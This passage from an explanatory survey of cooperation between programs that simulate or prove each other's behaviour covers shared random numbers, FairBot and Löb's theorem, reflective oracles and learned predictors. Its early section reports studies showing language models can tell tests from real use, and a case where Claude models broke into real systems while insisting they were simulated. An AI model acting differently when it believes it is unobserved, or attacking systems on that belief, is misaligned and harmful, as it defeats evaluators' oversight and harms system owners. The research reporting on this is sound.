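The learning rule can also undermine cooperation without any detection. If it updates the policy only on the real agents' actions, defecting earns $1 more after every record, and the policy drifts towards defection. To train cooperation, the designer also has to credit the simulated actions with the final payoff.

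There is good evidence that language models can tell many tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts of both kinds to 12 models and asked which were tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company did better than its older ones.

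Some of the signs were stylistic. Every model that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude models more like real use, and the difference remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the final messages. This matters less for a predictor that gives its copy the real input word for word, because the copy then has no difference to detect.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading models' internal activity could also separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behavior because of it as separate questions.

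Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

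An agent that made this mistake with the joint device would cooperate, because it would expect the agents above it to see what it did. In the cybersecurity tests, the model used the same belief to justify attacking, since an attack on a simulated system would harm no one.

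## Nested simulations that share random numbers and reuse results

The joint simulation device needs an operator whom every player trusts. In a 2025 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Cooper and colleagues show that programs can do without such an operator if they all read the same list of random numbers. The list determines when each simulation stops, so a program can simulate several players over several rounds and still finish.

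### The growth of the simulation tree

An epsilon-grounded program with a small ε rarely finishes if each call can start two simulations, as in a three-player game where it simulates both opponents. If each call runs both simulations with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new calls on average, so the tree has an average of (2 − 2ε)ⁿ calls at depth n. At ε = 0.01, that is about 4 calls at depth 2 and 926 at depth 10. Setting ε above 1/2 would keep the tree small, but the program would act without simulating its opponents more than half the time.

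A program can instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone $1, including itself, and each defector keeps $2. The program copies the simulated player's move, and nobody gains by defecting if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because they punish by defecting, which hurts everyone.

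In another of their games, player 1 does need to know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give all three players $3 or take $8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or take $3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets $6, and player 2 or 3 could gain $5 by defecting. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be responding to a defection by player 3. If player 1 guesses wrong, it gives $3 to the player who defected first.

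### One list of numbers for every program

The shared list contains random numbers between 0 and 1. Cooper and colleagues' "correlated" program uses it like this:

```
correlated(programs, numbers):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below epsilon
    history = []
    for depth = 0 to T - 1:
        rest = numbers with the first T - depth removed
        moves = [run p on rest, for each p in programs]
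        add moves to history
    return respond(history)
```

The program first finds T, the number of entries in the list before the first one below ε. If T is 0, it makes its opening move without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs every program in the game, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. It starts with the version that begins at the entry below ε, where every program makes its opening move, and then adds back the earlier entries one at a time. The results form a history of T rounds, and the program responds to that history.

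Here is a case with three players, ε = 0.1 and T = 2:

```
numbers: 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, ...

round 1: run all three on 0.04, 0.81, ...           (T = 0)
round 2: run all three on 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, ...     (T = 1)
             each first runs all three on 0.04, 0.81, ...
real move: respond to rounds 1 and 2
```

Every simulation receives a list with at least one number removed from the front, so its T is smaller than that of the program that called it. No chain of calls can be longer than the original T. This bound fails if the list has no number below ε, but that has probability zero.

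A simulated program receives only the remaining numbers, which look like any other random list. It can't compute how many numbers its caller removed, so it can't determine whether it is the real program.

The programs halt even if their epsilons differ, because the smallest epsilon sets the maximum depth and every call moves closer to the end. Oesterheld told Filan that differing epsilons make it hard to describe the programs as playing a repeated game, since they differ on which round is the first. Cooper and colleagues also prove that the process halts even if one player submits a quite different program. That program can even pass on the list without removing anything, provided it doesn't simulate itself and meets a few other conditions.

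### Saving results

The process always halts, but it needlessly repeats many simulations. In the example above, each real program runs 15 simulations, of which only 6 are different. The three runs on the list starting with 0.04 happen once for round 1 and again inside each of the three runs for round 2. In general, a program in a three-player game runs 4ᵀ − 1 simulations, of which only 3T are different.

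| T | Simulations run by one program | Different simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

At ε = 0.1, T is 20 or more in about one run in eight. Each extra level multiplies the work by four but is only 10 percent less likely than the level before, so the average running time is infinite even though every run ends. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens in any game where at least two of the programs use an epsilon below 1/2.

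The remedy is memoization, which saves the result of each simulation and looks it up when the same call recurs. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is then finite and polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest epsilon in use, provided that the rule for responding to a history also runs in polynomial time. If the time to respond is proportional to the length of the history, the average total running time grows no faster than 1/ε². In the three-player game, a program runs 27 different simulations on average at ε = 0.1 and 297 at ε = 0.01.

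A saved result is exact because running the same programs with the same random numbers would give the same answer. A stored rollout of an older policy is only an estimate of what the current policy would do. If training changes a program's weights, the designer has to discard the saved results and start again.

Memoization can't stop the simulation regress by itself, because it can reuse a call's result only after that call has finished, and in the regress the earlier identical call hasn't finished. The shortened lists make the calls finish, and memoization then reduces the computation they need.

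Saving results also works only if the program takes its random numbers as an input. If it drew fresh numbers on every call, two calls could return different answers, and reusing the first answer would turn two independent draws into one.

### What shared numbers can achieve

With a small enough epsilon, correlated programs can sustain essentially the same payoffs as the joint device. These are all the feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum, the level the others could hold it down to. Feasible payoffs include those that players reach by using the shared numbers to coordinate.

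As with the joint device, the range includes outcomes that are very bad for one player. Oesterheld told Filan that he therefore has mixed feelings about such theorems, which game theorists often treat as good news.

Each program also has private random numbers, and the theorem requires the other programs to discourage it from using them. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a marker instead of a move, and the other programs can treat the marker as an offence. The simulation checks whether the program reads the numbers because no general method can determine whether its move depends on them.

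Filan found this rule hard to coordinate on, since a player might reasonably think that its private randomness is its own business. Oesterheld agreed that this was reasonable. Private randomness does no harm in some games, but it does in his example, where a thief picks one of 20 resources at random and the other players can stop the theft only by guarding the right one.

The players also have to agree on where the shared numbers come from. If two of them use different public sources, they are in the same position as players with no shared numbers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits in its program. The programs combine these strings with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1, and use the result as the seed for a random number generator. As long as the others choose their strings at random, no player can bias the result.

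A seed of fixed length can produce only a limited number of lists, so the nesting has a maximum depth. A program that could detect it was at that depth could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that with a long enough seed, finding the maximum would take too much computation to be worthwhile, but they leave this for later work. In a training environment, the designer can supply the numbers directly.

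### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues use a game to show what goes wrong without shared random numbers. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect by running off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces.
- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.
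- If at least two hire lawyers, all three get 9, even if the third tries to defect.
- Otherwise a defector gets 14 and everyone else gets nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get the 14.

A single lawyer is useless against a defector, so the other two pirates have to hire lawyers at the same time.

Correlated programs can do this. They all read the same list, so they see the same history. Each cooperates if that history contains only cooperation, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate that first defects in the real round gains 4 pieces. If it first defects in an earlier, simulated round, the other two both hire lawyers and it loses at least 1. At ε = 0.1, a first defection is nine times as likely to come in a simulated round as in the real one, so defecting loses at least 9 pieces for every 4 it gains. Cooperation is stable for any ε up to 1/5.

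Now suppose each program has only a private list. The "uncorrelated" version of the program works as before, but passes its own list to every program it simulates. Oesterheld told Filan the result was "complete fiction". One pirate may simulate a history in which pirate 1 defected and everyone joined in the punishment, while another simulates a history in which nobody ever defected. In the real game, the first pirate hires a lawyer and the second cooperates, so the punishment fails.

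Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting with probability 3/4. Its program decides using the number just after the first one below ε. None of the simulations removes that number, so pirate 1 defects either in all the rounds that a particular opponent simulates or in none of them. Each opponent therefore sees a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other opponent sees and of what pirate 1 actually does.

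Suppose the other two hire lawyers when they see a defection. Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, which averages 13:

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10¾

The other two could defect in response instead. Pirate 1 then gets 14 whenever it defects. When it cooperates, it gets 10 only if neither of the others defects, which has probability 1/16:

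(3/4) × 14 + (1/4) × (1/16) × 10 = 10 21/32

Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of responses outperforms the better of these two. Pirate 1 therefore earns at least 10 21/32 pieces, compared with 10 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

The probability matters. The same calculation for other probabilities gives these averages for pirate 1:

| Probability of defecting | Others respond with lawyers | Others respond by defecting |
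|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Lawyers deter a pirate that always defects but not one that defects occasionally, while the reverse is true of defecting in response. Neither response deters a pirate that defects with probability 3/4. The other pirates can't adjust their response to that probability, because all the rounds in one simulated history depend on the same random draw.

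Cooper and colleagues prove that a cleverer way of running the simulations wouldn't help in this game, provided that programs learn about each other only by simulation and none uses failure to halt as a threat. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its simulations are at least t levels deep, where t is the greatest depth they reach with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2 can detect these defections only by simulating deeper than t, so to deter them it must reach level t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach level t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

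### When separate simulations are enough

Private lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated programs can then sustain any payoffs the players can reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum.

The game in which player 1 can move $3 between the other two is of this kind. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q dollars on average. Player 3 sees a defection with probability of at least q(1 − ε) and responds by defecting, which costs player 2 $3. Player 1 sees one equally often and takes another $3. Player 2's average change is therefore at most

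5q − 6q(1 − ε)

This is negative when ε is below 1/6. It makes no difference whether players 1 and 3 punish in the same run, because the two losses add. In the pirates' game, a lawyer has no effect unless a second pirate hires one too.

Because uncorrelated programs keep a history, they can sustain some outcomes that the original grounded program can't, even with two players. In the trust game, one such outcome is that the second player returns $2 or $4 about equally often. The second player can return $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even ones, which looks like a coin toss from the outside. The first player's program then keeps its money if it sees $2 in an odd round.

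They fail, however, in a slightly harsher trust game. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it, which doubles it to $6. The second player then returns $4 or nothing. If the second player secretly returns nothing with probability q, a first player with one independent simulation sends the money with probability 1 − q. The second player earns

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars

An honest second player earns $2. A player that cheats a quarter of the time earns $2.25, and one that cheats at any rate below one half earns more than $2. Rare cheating is the problem here because the cheater gains $4 when it succeeds and loses only $2 when the first player catches it.

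Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the first player run two independent simulations and send the money only if both return $4. A second player who cheats with probability q then earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is below $2 for any q above zero and about $1.69 at q = 0.25. The extra run can't start a growing tree of simulations, because the second player's program returns $4 without simulating anyone.

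### Several predictors watching one agent

The same arithmetic applies when an environment uses more than one predictor. Suppose an agent gains $1 by defecting and pays a $10 fine only if two predictors both forecast that it will defect. Each predictor runs its own copy of the agent with its own random numbers. An agent that defects with probability q then pays the fine with probability q², so it earns q − 10q² dollars a turn on average. It does best by defecting 5 percent of the time, which earns it an average of 2.5 cents a turn, while always defecting would lose it $9 a turn.

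Requiring agreement makes rare defection profitable, even though it seems like a sensible protection against false alarms. The majority vote of three copies in Newcomb's problem had the same weakness.

If both copies use the same random numbers, they defect together and the fine has probability q. The agent then averages −9q dollars, so it does best by never defecting. Two separate fines of $5, one for each predictor, have the same effect without shared numbers because they add up. Sharing the numbers works only if the agent has no other source of randomness, such as a clock or an outside service, that could make the two copies disagree.

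A single predictor can have trouble with private randomness too. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns an agent's probabilities but not its actual move. In one example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps Alice's money. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding whether to lend.

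Some cooperation is possible when Alice's simulation reveals the exact move, as with the Bobble assistant, but not when it reveals only probabilities. In that case, Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she gains on average by lending to any robot that cooperates more than 83.3 percent of the time, so Bob chooses a rate close to that. This leaves her with almost no profit from lending. Since she can't recover her $2,000, the only equilibrium is for her to walk away without paying for the simulation.

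Alice's weakness is that she responds optimally to whatever cooperation rate she finds. She could fix this if she could commit to rejecting any robot that sometimes defects. She also does better with a more cautious way to lend. Suppose she can lend on terms that halve both players' profits but limit her loss to $25,000, and the robot can't tell which terms she chose. If its cooperation rate falls below about 88 percent, she switches to the cautious terms, which Bob likes less. Kovařík and colleagues show that Bob then usually submits a robot that cooperates at about that rate, and that both players make a profit if simulation is cheap enough.

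## Proofs and mutually consistent beliefs in place of simulation

A program can also predict what another program will do by proving it or by consulting mutually consistent beliefs about both programs. Neither method involves running the other program or looking up an old run.

### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program they call FairBot:

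```
fairbot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(fairbot) returns "cooperate"
    if there is one: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return "defect"
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. With the standard payoffs, an unconditional defector gets $1 against FairBot and an unconditional cooperator gets $3.

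Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is harder to see, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates and neither has code that lets it go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, got this wrong at first.

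### Löb's theorem

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result from logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

The assumption is much stronger than it sounds. A consistent system can't prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 has a proof, then 1 + 1 = 3", because by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

The theorem follows from a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if S has a proof, then P is true".

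1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
3. Step 2 ends with exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, step 2 gives P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. By their code, A is true if B has a proof, and B is true if A has a proof. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. This is the assumption Löb's theorem requires, so "A and B" has a proof. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

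The argument doesn't involve running either program. It uses only the fact that each one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs can therefore be written in different programming languages, and can even use different axioms if these have enough in common.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as written isn't a real program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch gives it a limit of k characters per proof, so that the search always ends. If k is too small for any relevant proof, two such programs defect. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the programs cooperate whenever both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

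The proof can fit within a large enough limit k, even though it has to describe a search that includes proofs of its own length. It can describe that search without carrying it out, and it only has to mention the number k, which takes 20 binary digits to write for a limit of a million.

Finding the proof can still take a great deal of computation. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so a program can't check them one by one. Duclaux and colleagues have formalised such programs in the proof checker Lean, which lets a computer verify the outcome of a match. A few of their theorems depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

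### Which statement the program tries to prove

Small changes to the statement a program tries to prove can reverse the outcome. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent defects will defect against each other, even though each looks more cooperative than FairBot. If there is a proof that both defect, then both do. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof, so both defect.

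The friendlier program does even worse against FairBot. By a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and so it can't prove that any statement lacks a proof. The friendlier program cooperates only when a certain proof doesn't exist, so FairBot can't prove that it will cooperate, and defects. FairBot likewise defects only when a proof doesn't exist, so the friendlier program can't prove that FairBot will defect. It cooperates and gets nothing. (This argument assumes no limit on proof length.)

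PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, faces the same obstacle. FairBot defects against the unconditional defector only because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues show that if PrudentBot looked for both proofs in Peano arithmetic alone, it could not cooperate with itself.

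A third variant looks for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two of these programs cooperate with each other.

### Proof-based and grounded programs together

People who write their programs separately may choose different methods, but Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot still cooperates with an epsilon-grounded program, which sometimes cooperates by default and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action.

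The argument uses Löb's theorem again. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded program, because both its default and the move it copies are "cooperate". So if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The match also doesn't need a long chain of simulations, because FairBot searches for proofs without running its opponent.

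This is even easier for the variant that tries to prove the weaker statement. It doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the grounded program's code shows directly that the program cooperates if its opponent does.

Oesterheld treats the random draw as an input, an endless string of random bits. If epsilon is 1/2ⁿ, the program uses its default when the first n bits are all zero. The proofs then have to cover only two cases, strings that begin with n zeros and all other strings.

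Oesterheld concludes that any two of FairBot, its weaker-statement variant, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate in equilibrium if epsilon is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot tolerates the grounded program's occasional default. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is incompatible with all four.

### What a proof-based predictor rewards

In Newcomb's problem, a proof-based predictor would fill the opaque box only if it could prove the agent takes one box. An agent that takes one box if it can prove the box is full, and otherwise takes both, would earn $1,000,000 by the same argument as for two FairBots. This result depends on which statements the two programs try to prove, just as the result with a depth limit depends on the default answer. If the predictor instead filled the box unless it could prove two-boxing, and the agent took one box unless it could prove the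 box was empty, the box would be empty.

An agent that does the opposite of what it can prove gets nothing. If the predictor could prove that this agent takes one box, the agent could find the same proof, conclude that the box is full and take both. So there is no such proof, and the box is empty. The agent then fails to prove that the box is full, so it takes only that box.

Such a predictor rewards agents whose choices are easy to prove. Two policies that always one-box can earn very different amounts if one is a single line of code and the other is a network whose choice the predictor can't prove. This also makes training difficult, because the reward doesn't increase as a policy gets closer to having a provable choice, only when the proof succeeds.

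Running a network once proves what it does if it only maps an observation to an action. Proof is harder when the network reasons about its predictor. FairBot's code shows that it will cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. For a large trained network, someone would have to derive a similar rule from the weights, which may be impossible. Duclaux and colleagues point out that other agents can often query a deployed model without access to its weights.

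A proof-based predictor is therefore not yet practical when the agent is a large network. It is more realistic when the network writes a short program to play in its place, as the language models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments do, because the predictor only has to prove something about the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces the proof with a language model that reads the opponent's code and infers what it does. This works on more programs, but FairBot's protection against exploitation depends on its proofs being correct, and a language model can misread the code.

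### Reflective oracles

Both programs could consult a source of predictions that already takes their reactions into account, instead of proving what the other program does. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer by computation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle.

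A question to the oracle has the form "does M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M is a program that returns 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers allow the oracle to handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose an agent asks whether it will one-box with probability greater than 0.5, then takes both boxes if the answer is yes and one box if the answer is no. A definite yes would make the probability of one-boxing 0, and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The agent then one-boxes with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer at that probability.

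If the predictor fills the box using an independent call to the oracle, the four combinations of box and choice are equally likely, and this agent averages $500,500. That is close to what it earns from a predictor that stops at random, but here neither side runs a simulation.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle with correct answers to all such questions exists, but it isn't always unique. If an agent does whatever the oracle predicts, a definite yes and a definite no are both correct, so what the agent does depends on which oracle it has.

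Consistent predictions don't by themselves produce cooperation. Fallenstein and colleagues build agents that use the oracle to find the action with the best consequences, treating the other players' behaviour as fixed. These agents always play a Nash equilibrium, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy. In Newcomb's problem they would take both boxes and find the opaque one empty.

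The oracle's answers to a small, closed set of questions can be computed. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the questions into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the answers, so any method for finding such equilibria will work. The contrary agent's single question becomes a three-player game.

The full oracle is harder to approximate. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce answers that eventually approach the right ones, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls a real-world version "at least distantly plausible", but finds it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. If several sets of answers are consistent, players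 who use different sets may expect different outcomes.

### NicerBot

NicerBot is a version of FairBot for agents with a reflective oracle. It cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. To match that probability, it can draw a random number p between 0 and 1 and ask the oracle whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is greater than p.

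Let x be the probability that NicerBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Then

x = ε + (1 − ε)x

The only solution is x = 1, so two copies always cooperate. If ε were 0, every value of x would be consistent. NicerBot behaves like the epsilon-grounded program, except that it calls the oracle instead of running a chain of simulations.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* criticises NicerBot for not being a best response to itself. This is true of the post's version, which adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating. An opponent of that version can defect with probability ε, still get full cooperation, and average 3 + ε dollars. In the version above, NicerBot cooperates less whenever the opponent defects more, and always cooperating is a best response for ε up to 2/3. The post also objects that NicerBot doesn't extend in any obvious way to a program like PrudentBot and doesn't follow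 from a general theory of decisions. These two objections apply to both versions.

The post proposes giving each player a sample prediction that includes the opponent's prediction of that player, and so on. Programs can then exploit unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. But a commenter replied that real agents would have to produce these predictions themselves and would need a proof that their opponent follows the scheme. If they had that proof, they could use it to cooperate directly.

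### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, starts from agents that learn their predictions. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a "universe" that describes the agent's own policy together with everything else, including other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its observations, and it chooses the action that, taken as evidence, makes it expect the highest future rewards.

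The main results require a "grain of truth", which means that the agent's initial beliefs give positive probability to the universe it is in. The agent's predictions of itself and others then converge to the truth.

This condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose agent 1 has a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and agent 2's best policy isn't on it. Adding that policy changes agent 1's beliefs, which may change its own best policy. Agent 2 may then have to extend its list too, which can change its policy again. The list therefore has to be rich enough from the start to include the best policies of agents that use it. The paper achieves this in two ways, one with reflective oracles and one with a new oracle that reports the predictions of a general-purpose learner whose hypotheses include programs that consult the same oracle.

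The paper illustrates the resulting behaviour with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents care only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The two agents are identical but don't know it. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy, and probability 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from a wide range of policies.

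If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. If it isn't, cooperating earns 1 less. So each agent defects until it thinks that a copy is more likely than not. But every round of matching moves is evidence for a copy. Suppose α is 0.1 and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining independent policies:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Independent policies that still fit | Probability of a copy |
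|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.64 |

After four rounds, both agents switch to cooperation and keep cooperating. With the standard payoffs, the threshold would be one third and they would switch after three rounds. The threshold is also one third for an agent whose forecast is sometimes forced to match its action.

The outcome depends heavily on the initial beliefs. If a fifth of the independent policies always defect, the probability that the other agent is a copy never rises above about 0.36, and the agents defect forever. The paper argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

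These agents are rewarded for treating their own action as evidence about similar agents. Policy selection can reach the same choice by comparing whole policies, but these agents compare single actions, and their uncertainty about their own policies links those actions to what similar agents do. An agent that overestimates the similarity may cooperate with one that will defect anyway.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent can learn exactly what happens when it follows its usual policy and still be wrong about what would happen if it didn't. The paper proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies an equilibrium. For example, an agent that always takes both boxes could believe that taking only one leads to disaster, and so never try it.

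### What a trained sequence model can approximate

The agents in these theorems are incomputable, and according to the paper, a practical approximation will probably lack the grain of truth. Nobody yet knows how much of the theory's benefit such an approximation would keep. The oracle also gives all agents the same precomputed set of consistent predictions, which separately trained networks wouldn't have.

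A trained sequence model, such as a transformer trained on records of agents that predict one another, can approximate the part that predicts actions and observations together. It returns a prediction without simulating anyone, so it can't enter the regress. It can also reason explicitly, to a fixed depth, about what the other agent expects. According to the paper, this reasoning gives the model more computation but no new evidence, and an ideal predictor wouldn't need it.

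A designer could therefore train such a model now and have it choose the action with the highest predicted reward, but the theorems' guarantees would not apply. Standard training adjusts weights on batches of past data instead of updating exact probabilities over universes, and no one yet knows whether it can produce the same foresight.

The training data also determines whether the model treats its action as evidence. Suppose half the rollouts of Newcomb's problem come from a policy that one-boxes 90 percent of the time and half from a policy that one-boxes 10 percent of the time, and the predictor makes each forecast by sampling independently from the policy that is playing. Across all rollouts, the opaque box is full 82 percent of the time after one-boxing and 18 percent of the time after two-boxing. A model with no information about which policy it is following will estimate that one-boxing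 is worth $639,000 more than two-boxing.

If the model can tell, the advantage disappears, as it does for any learner facing an independent forecast. Continued training on the model's own rollouts can also remove the advantage, because those rollouts all come from nearly the same policy.
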